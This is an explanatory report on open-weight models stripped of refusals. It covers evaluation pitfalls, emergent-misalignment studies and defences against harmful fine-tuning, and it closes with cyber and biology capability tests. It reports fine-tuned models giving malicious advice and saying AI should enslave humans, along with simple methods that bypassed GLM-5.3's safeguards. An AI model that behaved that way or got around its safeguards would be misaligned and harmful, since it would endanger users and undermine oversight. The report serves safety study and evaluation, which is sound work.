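The grader would correctly put the rate of unsafe replies at 90% for an uncensored model whose true rate is 90%, but at about 15% for an original model whose true rate is 2%. This would make the original look much less safe than it is and understate the effect of removing the refusals.

Tone can cause errors in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apologetic opening alone could shift a grader's preferences by up to 98%. Since uncensored models rarely apologise, a grader may give them lower scores partly because of their tone.

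*A Coin Flip for Safety* also collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the grader on only 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps its two percentages). On a balanced selection of these replies, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. These cases were unusually difficult because one grader had already flagged every reply, and most replies came from attacks that can garble a model's writing. The human labels measured whether the model complied, so a program that would never run could still count as harmful.

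Results also depend on the choice of test questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on school mathematics. With the same grader, the fine-tuned model scored as safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Judging whether a technical answer is correct often takes an expert, but experts can disagree. For *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 replies for harm, and their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model grader ranked the replies in a broadly similar order but scored them 18.4 points higher on average than the specialists did.

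Psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three of them rated 360 model replies using the same instructions, and their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality they were rating. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different priorities, not carelessness. One psychiatrist might put immediate safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person talking. An average of their scores would therefore not represent the judgment of any of them.

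Graders sometimes disagree because they define "harm" differently. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two people graded medical answers, and their agreement on whether an answer was harmful was low (kappa 0.22). One judged only what the answer said, while the other also considered what would happen to the patient, so they disagreed about garbled replies to emergencies. Researchers need to define harm before grading an uncensored model, which may produce plenty of text that is offensive but useless, or that looks harmless but is dangerously wrong.

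### Why one training run is not enough

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing it gives a slightly different model from the same data and settings. To measure how much this matters, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models, a 1B Llama and a 7B Mistral, on two harmless collections of about 14,600 instructions and answers. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With some further runs, this gave them 150 versions to test on 440 unsafe requests.

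Fine-tuning made every combination of model and data less safe on average, but by an uncertain amount. In the most extreme case, the 1B Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Two teams that each ran the training once could have got those two figures and attributed the difference to their methods. Repeated runs by Cao and colleagues also gave different results, so the problem extends beyond this experiment.

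Fraser and colleagues did further runs to test whether the fine-tuning process itself had made the Llama less safe. When they trained it on its own answers to the same instructions, its safety fell much less. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the new content or style of the human-written answers.

A single version can also give different results from one test to the next. One fine-tuned Llama responded to a request for racist abuse by scolding the user in one test and writing the abuse in another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four unmodified open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times with different seeds and amounts of randomness. Depending on the model, the verdict changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Some of those changes were grading mistakes, but a study that collects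 one answer per prompt can't distinguish random variation or grading mistakes from a real effect.

### Lost ability and invented answers

Getting past a model's refusals can make its answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then using existing jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. In the worst case, accuracy in mathematics fell by 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested five Claude models and found that the loss was smaller in more capable models, though it tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning.

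Most jailbreaks change only the prompt, not the model's weights, so these figures do not apply directly to uncensored models. Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 kept its multiple-choice scores, but multiple-choice tests might not detect a decline in long written answers.

Fine-tuning can also lead a model to invent more. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets, most of them full of bad answers of one kind, and measured how eight behaviors changed on other subjects. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

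(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀)

Here *r*₀ is how often the original model showed the behavior and *r*₁ is how often the fine-tuned one did. If a model made things up in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% after, the change would be 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5. For invented answers, the average change was 0.73 in Ministral-3-14B and almost zero in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B.

Some of Ministral's made-up answers may reflect a lack of knowledge, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. Several models also became less coherent. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent replies dropped by about 27 points. The researchers didn't grade incoherent replies, so the model's other results cover only the coherent ones.

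These datasets were chosen to make models misbehave, so the figures are not typical of training that only removes refusals. Still, a model that has learned to answer everything may also be less likely to say that it doesn't know.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change a model's behavior on subjects that the training never mentioned. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this in February 2025 and published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then began to give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment and also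 found it in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

The 20% figure probably overstates how common such answers were. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the examples. They also tested models fine-tuned only to stop refusing, which complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The models trained on flawed code usually still refused such requests, so a refusal test would have missed their misalignment. Removing refusals alone does not seem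 to cause emergent misalignment, but it may make a model more vulnerable to it. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang's team in which the effect was stronger in helpful-only models than in safety-trained ones.

The effect has been inconsistent across open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on flawed code, using two seeds for each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed, so a single run of those models could have given either result. Larger models were generally more susceptible.

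Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behavior changed. The average change across all eight behaviors ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.57 in Ministral-3-14B, and the 70B Llama 3.3 had the second-largest change, at 0.31. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing larger than 70B and averaged over many kinds of training, including bad financial advice. When they trained on flawed code and tested with the original eight questions, they too got an average misalignment rate of zero. Their wider test, however, found an increase in discriminatory answers that the eight questions had missed.

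Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the bad answers were probably the cause. But each combination of model and data had only one run, and the fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain that model's near-zero result. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a large effect in Llama 3.3 70B. After training on risky financial data, the model went from no misaligned answers to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

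Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment this way in five of the seven affected runs, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues, who had followed Qwen2.5-Coder through its training, doubted that it would be enough.

This complicates research that uses an uncensored model to study deception or hostility. If the model lies to a simulated employer, the tendency may come from the original model or from whatever its modifier trained it on, and researchers can't tell which from the transcript alone.

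### What a sound study reports

A sound study tests the modified and unmodified models with the same prompts, tools and grader. A better one also tests a copy of the unmodified model that has been fine-tuned for the same amount on harmless answers, as Domingues and colleagues did. If that copy also starts inventing facts, the fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause than the removal of refusals.

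A reliable study repeats both the training and the testing, and reports the range of results as well as the average. Fraser and colleagues suggest that five runs of one model can be more useful than single runs of five models. Larsen recommends testing with about ten answers per prompt when the settings vary. A team that can train a very large model only once can still report a big change, but it has little basis for ranking two methods whose scores differ by only a few points.

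The study also measures ordinary ability before and after the modification, including long written answers and tasks with several steps if the model will act as an agent. If an uncensored model fails at a dangerous task and has also become worse at harmless tasks of the same kind, its failure is little evidence of what the original model could do in more skilled hands. The failure is much better evidence of a real limit if the model does those harmless tasks as well as before.

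Finally, the study identifies exactly what it tested. "Uncensored Llama 3 8B" could describe dozens of models. Readers need to know the original release, who modified it, whether anyone compressed the weights to save memory, how much randomness the tester allowed, and which scaffold and grader the tester used. Changing the scaffold alone can multiply a score. People sometimes replace a shared file without changing its name, so the study should also record the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that will almost certainly change if even one weight changes.

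## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

Because fine-tuning removes refusals so cheaply, developers have looked for ways to make harmful modification harder. They can leave dangerous material out of pretraining, train the finished model so that its refusals better withstand later changes, or try to remove dangerous knowledge after the model learns it. Leaving material out has worked best so far, though mainly for biology, and a well-prepared attacker can still reverse it.

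### What a developer can hope for

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sets out the developer's problem in a formula. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise *H*(*A*(θ)) while keeping *U*(θ) ≥ *u*

Here *A*(θ) is the model after an attacker has fine-tuned it, and *H* is the share of harmful requests it then answers. *U* is the released model's score on ordinary tasks, and *u* is the lowest score the developer will accept. The developer must choose θ without knowing *A*, while the attacker can study θ and try again after each failure.

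Safeguards also have to leave useful fine-tuning possible. A hospital that trains a model on discharge notes uses the same procedure as an attacker who trains it on harmful answers, so the hospital could not adapt a model that resisted every change.

No safeguard can be made impossible to remove, because anyone with the weights can keep training the model for as long as they can pay for it. In the extreme case, they would be building a new model with the released one as a starting point. A safeguard can only make removal more expensive, and it stops mattering once switching to an unprotected model of similar ability would be cheaper.

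The need for computing power is the weakest barrier to removing a model's safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone equipped to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run several thousand for little extra money. Suitable training data may be harder to get.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of data filtering in a language model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only how they filtered the text. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set and 9.36% of those in a smaller set used at the end of training.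 In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller set, and they dropped only 4.96% of that set. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The team tested what the models had learned by asking harmless questions on subjects close to biological threats. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never showed the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, though their general knowledge did not suffer.

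The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, which is the basis for the tenfold improvement Casper reported. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken safeguards by accident. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining.

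Ten thousand steps is still not much training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such run costs about $50, provided that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. They used harmless texts and test questions from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

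Maiwald's team left viral proteins out of the training data for models that process protein sequences instead of sentences. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others, and the effect grew with model size. But most of the missing sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. The team trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes are uncertain. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the data or the models.

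A more precise filter can remove more of a subject while doing less damage to neighboring ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their best method replaced individual medical words and phrases with a blank marker that the model was not trained to predict, rather than dropping whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

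In Rathi and Radford's tests, the model trained with blanked-out words learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to do this. The model trained without the medical documents did much worse, refusing unrelated requests almost as often as medical ones.

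### Why halving the data did so little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less encouraging results. It filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology, out of the pretraining text for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability and no such cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two reached similar scores in biology, which suggests that the missing data was not important.

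The most likely explanation is that removing half of the documents on a topic still leaves enough for a model to learn from. If 40 documents describe the same laboratory technique, 20 would remain, which is probably enough, whereas O'Brien's strict filter aimed to catch all 40. The gap between Rathi and Radford's two methods also suggests that thoroughness matters a great deal.

OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training data, but gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways too, and some other advantage of gpt-oss could have made up for the missing text. O'Brien's biology tests mostly measured factual knowledge, while OpenAI's included tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment, where general reasoning helps.

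Model size may also matter. gpt-oss has about 17 times as many parameters as O'Brien's models, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, as did Maiwald's team, but neither group tested models with more than three billion parameters. OpenAI has published too little about its filter for anyone to tell which of these differences mattered most.

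Wallace and colleagues suggest that if the extra biology data made so little difference to o4-mini, an attacker may not quickly gain much by adding such data back to gpt-oss.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise, uncommon and separable from what the model needs for other work. Much of the worrying knowledge in biology is like this. A model can't easily deduce the result of an experiment that is missing from its training data, and only a small share of web pages report such results. The separation isn't perfect, since O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents and Rathi and Radford's models lost a little knowledge of biology along with the medical knowledge they were meant to lose.

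In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need largely the same skills. To repair a flaw that lets outsiders read a hospital's files, a programmer has to understand how they would get in. A filter strict enough to remove that understanding would also remove much ordinary programming knowledge, making the model less useful to people like Andrew Ng's team, who wanted to check their own code. If a filter removed only explicit accounts of attacks, a good programming model could still work out a lot for itself, especially if it could run code to test its guesses. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions about filtering. The gpt-oss tests give a further reason for doubt, because the model was limited in cybersecurity mostly by its general weakness as an agent, not by a lack of the kind of knowledge a filter could remove.

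Filtering training data changes what a model knows more than how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehavior than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that being abusive, or agreeing to a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text.

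### Training a model to resist later changes

A developer can also rehearse the attack. In tamper-resistant training, it fine-tunes a copy of its own model on harmful examples, records how the weights moved, and trains the original to stay safe after a similar move. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes a recent version. It stores the whole move as δ, the attacked weights minus the original ones, and trains the model to make this quantity small:

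α*L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α)*L*(θ)

*L* measures how poorly the model predicts safe replies. The first term is for the model after the simulated attack, the second is for the model before it, and α sets the balance between them. Earlier methods computed a new attack for every training step, so simulating long attacks took too much computation. This method reuses each δ for many steps.

The researchers tested the method mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned the protected model on one collection of harmful examples, it answered 18.2% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training, which is the 67.5% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. With a different collection, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, a reduction of 6%. All three improvements in the abstract come from the collection on which the method did best.

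Such uneven results are common. Casper and colleagues note that researchers usually train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against more varied attacks might protect models more broadly. They add that methods that withstand longer fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is meant to remove a trained model's knowledge of a subject. One common method trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text resemble noise, while its activations on other text change little. The model then does badly on tests of the subject, but the knowledge may still be there. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that a very small amount of further training can restore most of it, even when the new examples have nothing to do with the subject. Unrelated examples can't have taught the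 model the missing facts, so the unlearning must have mostly hidden them.

Rathi and Radford compared this kind of unlearning directly with filtering. Their largest unlearned model started out worse on medical text than the filtered models. To catch up with a normal model, though, it needed only one-thirteenth as much training as the model trained on text with the medical words blanked out.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that unlearned knowledge returns because unlearning mostly alters the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which further training restores most easily. The paper introduces a method that alters weaker patterns instead, and less of the biology and cybersecurity knowledge came back in its tests. Other groups have often found that new safeguards last for far fewer training steps than their designers reported, so this method needs outside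 testing too.

Unlearning can still cover a gap that filtering leaves, since a filtered model can use dangerous information supplied with the question. When O'Brien's team added an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, their filtered models became much worse at using such information. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The team also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

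### TamperBench

Researchers have tested most of these defences in their own ways, which makes the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, put 21 open-weight models through the same set of tests. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had trained to resist tampering.

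An automatic grader gave each reply to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. The team subjected every model to nine kinds of tampering, including ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful intent, and searched through 40 settings for each. They then reported the highest harm score among the settings that satisfied

*M* ≥ 0.9 *M*₀

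where *M*₀ and *M* are the model's scores before and after tampering on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, a ruined model could pass for a dangerous one. When the team ignored it, one Qwen model's replies scored as highly harmful even though its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen from 59% to 18%.

For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a harm score above 0.74 while meeting the condition. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Added defences made little difference. One defended Llama scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the original. Another, trained with TAR, scored 0.12 lower than the original, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before tampering was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers.

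Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full range of tampering. Some did better against a much weaker attack, which used less training and mostly harmless data. After the team had tuned one defence for that attack, it cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences may therefore be more useful against careless fine-tuning than against someone determined to remove the refusals.

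The harm scores are imperfect because a convincing reply can be wrong. Picking the highest of many scores also probably inflates the result a little, though not nearly enough to explain rises of this size. *TamperBench* tested only whether refusals survive, so its results are not evidence against filtering. The University of Waterloo announced the study under the title *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, but the models tested are far smaller than the best open-weight models. Larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to modify in preliminary tests. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the study's senior researchers, does not take the results as a case against open weights, which she calls essential to AI research and accountability.

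### Restoring refusals lost by accident

Safeguards are much easier to maintain when the person fine-tuning the model wants them to work. A company whose fine-tuned model has lost some of its refusals could train them back in, but that takes computing power and suitable examples. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that needs no further training. The method identifies the internal signal that accompanies refusal in the original model, then strengthens that signal in the fine-tuned model's weights, mainly where the weights respond to harmful requests.

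They tried the repair on five published models, fine-tuned from the 7B Llama 2-Chat and the 9B Gemma 2. For each model, the table shows the share of harmful requests in its field that it answered before and after the repair.

| Original model | Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | Medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat | Law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat | Finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
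| Gemma 2 | Medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 | Finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The Gemma finance model improved most but also lost the most ability, dropping five points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions. The other models' abilities changed little. When the team gave each model 1,000 ordinary instructions, the repair changed the rate of needless refusals by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while five other methods raised it by 5.7 to 98.5 points. Ordinary instructions are an easy test, though, because a medical model also has to answer questions about overdoses and poisons, where needless refusals are more likely.

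The repair needs access to the original model, and the team had to adjust the repair's strength separately for each fine-tuned version. Chhabra and colleagues expect that sufficiently adaptive attackers could bypass it. Later fine-tuning could also weaken the refusals again, so the company might have to repeat the repair.

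## How dangerous are today's open models without refusals?

No known safeguard reliably survives deliberate modification, so the danger of an open-weight model depends largely on what it can do without refusals. Researchers have studied this most closely in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, published in September 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders that April. There is much less evidence about biology, and even less about what people do with uncensored models.

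### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for leading open-weight models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

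The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a full attack. One network has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking, so it lagged further on this test than the headline range suggests.

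AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and the scores don't show whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks are also easier to attack than a well-defended company's, because they have no staff or security software to stop an attack. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

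In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. Across all subjects, though, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. The difference between overall and hacking results was larger for DeepSeek V4. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put the model about eight months behind overall, but it was only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. A figure for the lag is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it comes from.

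Open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

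### From a crash to a working exploit

To use a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that makes the program do something its makers never intended. ExploitBench tests how well models write exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

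CAISI and Z.ai both ran the test, on different models. The table combines CAISI's results with Z.ai's, which come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Weights | CAISI's score | Z.ai's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | |
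| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | | 78.0% |

Comparisons between the columns are rough, because GLM-5.2 is the only model in both and its two scores are three points apart. Even so, GLM-5.3 came close in August to Mythos Preview's April score, which fits a lag of about four months. It still scored more than 20 points below the best closed models at the time.

Partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kimi K3 got nearly a third of the available credit in Z.ai's test, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it never ran arbitrary code, the final stage, on any of the 41 flaws. With their safeguards switched off, the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. In the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

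In OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, extra cybersecurity training barely raised the scores, but GLM-5.2 improved much more with further training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2, without changing its architecture, on a large and varied set of simulated tasks, including some that rewarded finding security flaws, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that exploit-writing ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Few attackers could match a leading developer's training operation, but the gpt-oss result evidently doesn't hold for every model and budget.

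*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai had not aimed for such a large rise in exploit-writing. The company wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of that skill, slightly ahead of every closed model in the comparison. Finding flaws is more useful for defence than writing exploits, because a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it. But the training that made the model better at finding flaws also made it better at writing the exploits that attackers need.

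### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, as part of a staged release, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were out.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had begun screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights, so two weeks spent improving the screening and monitoring would protect Z.ai's own service but not anyone attacked with a downloaded copy.

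CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Both models failed about seven times in eight, and the difference of six successes could easily be chance. An attacker who tests exploits on their own copy of a program can discard the failures and use one that works.

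Fasano and colleagues also tried simple methods of bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded 64% to 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison with Claude deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has had ample opportunity to prepare its own models for such methods. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to accept because other testers found even weaker resistance in Z.ai's models.

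CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. But when CAISI ran it as an agent and gave it ten exploit-writing tasks, it never refused. Security researchers routinely write exploits in test environments, so a request to do this doesn't look malicious in the way that a request to attack a named company does. AISI also reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. In cybersecurity, an uncensored GLM is probably not much more dangerous than the released one, which will already do most of the technical work.

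Exploits are only one part of an attack. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a nuisance for attackers and a danger to honest users.

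### Six versions of Firefox

Researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on software in use at the time, the Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so when its developer, Mozilla, fixes a flaw, the fix appears in the public code before users receive the update. During this period, which security researchers call the patch gap, anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet.

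In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to compromise each new version of Firefox, using only information that was public when that version came out. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

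The published repair was not always enough to build an attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file, so it had to add further stages to the attack. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should be harder in future.

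Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A newcomer would probably pay well over $1,000 for a first success and much less for later ones. The team spent about as much on Google Chrome as on Firefox and never succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

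None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work, so the team did not have to remove any refusals. Delaying the release of the weights gives defenders time to repair existing flaws, but the flaws in these attacks became public weeks after the weights did, so only faster updates would have helped. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow when a model needs less than two days.

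### Biology

Refusals matter more in biology, because models decline more of the dangerous questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, but answered many more, and in greater detail, than American models did. CAISI tested the released version, with its refusal training in place. An uncensored version would answer more questions, but the test doesn't show how many of those answers would be correct, because CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail.

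*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with practical work. The 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, one group with language models and the internet and the other with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant.

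Those percentages represent four and five people respectively, and a trial in which so few people finish can easily miss a moderate benefit. People with access to the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help). The trial is good evidence that models of that period did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, though they may still have helped somewhat.

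The trial also can't settle the question for later models. Participants used models from mid-2025, which are weaker than those now publicly available. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI ranks alongside a closed model from December 2025. The trial didn't cover trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. Newer models score higher on tests, but they may not help novices more, because the practical skill that the participants lacked is hard to learn from text. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out.

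### What the number of modified models means

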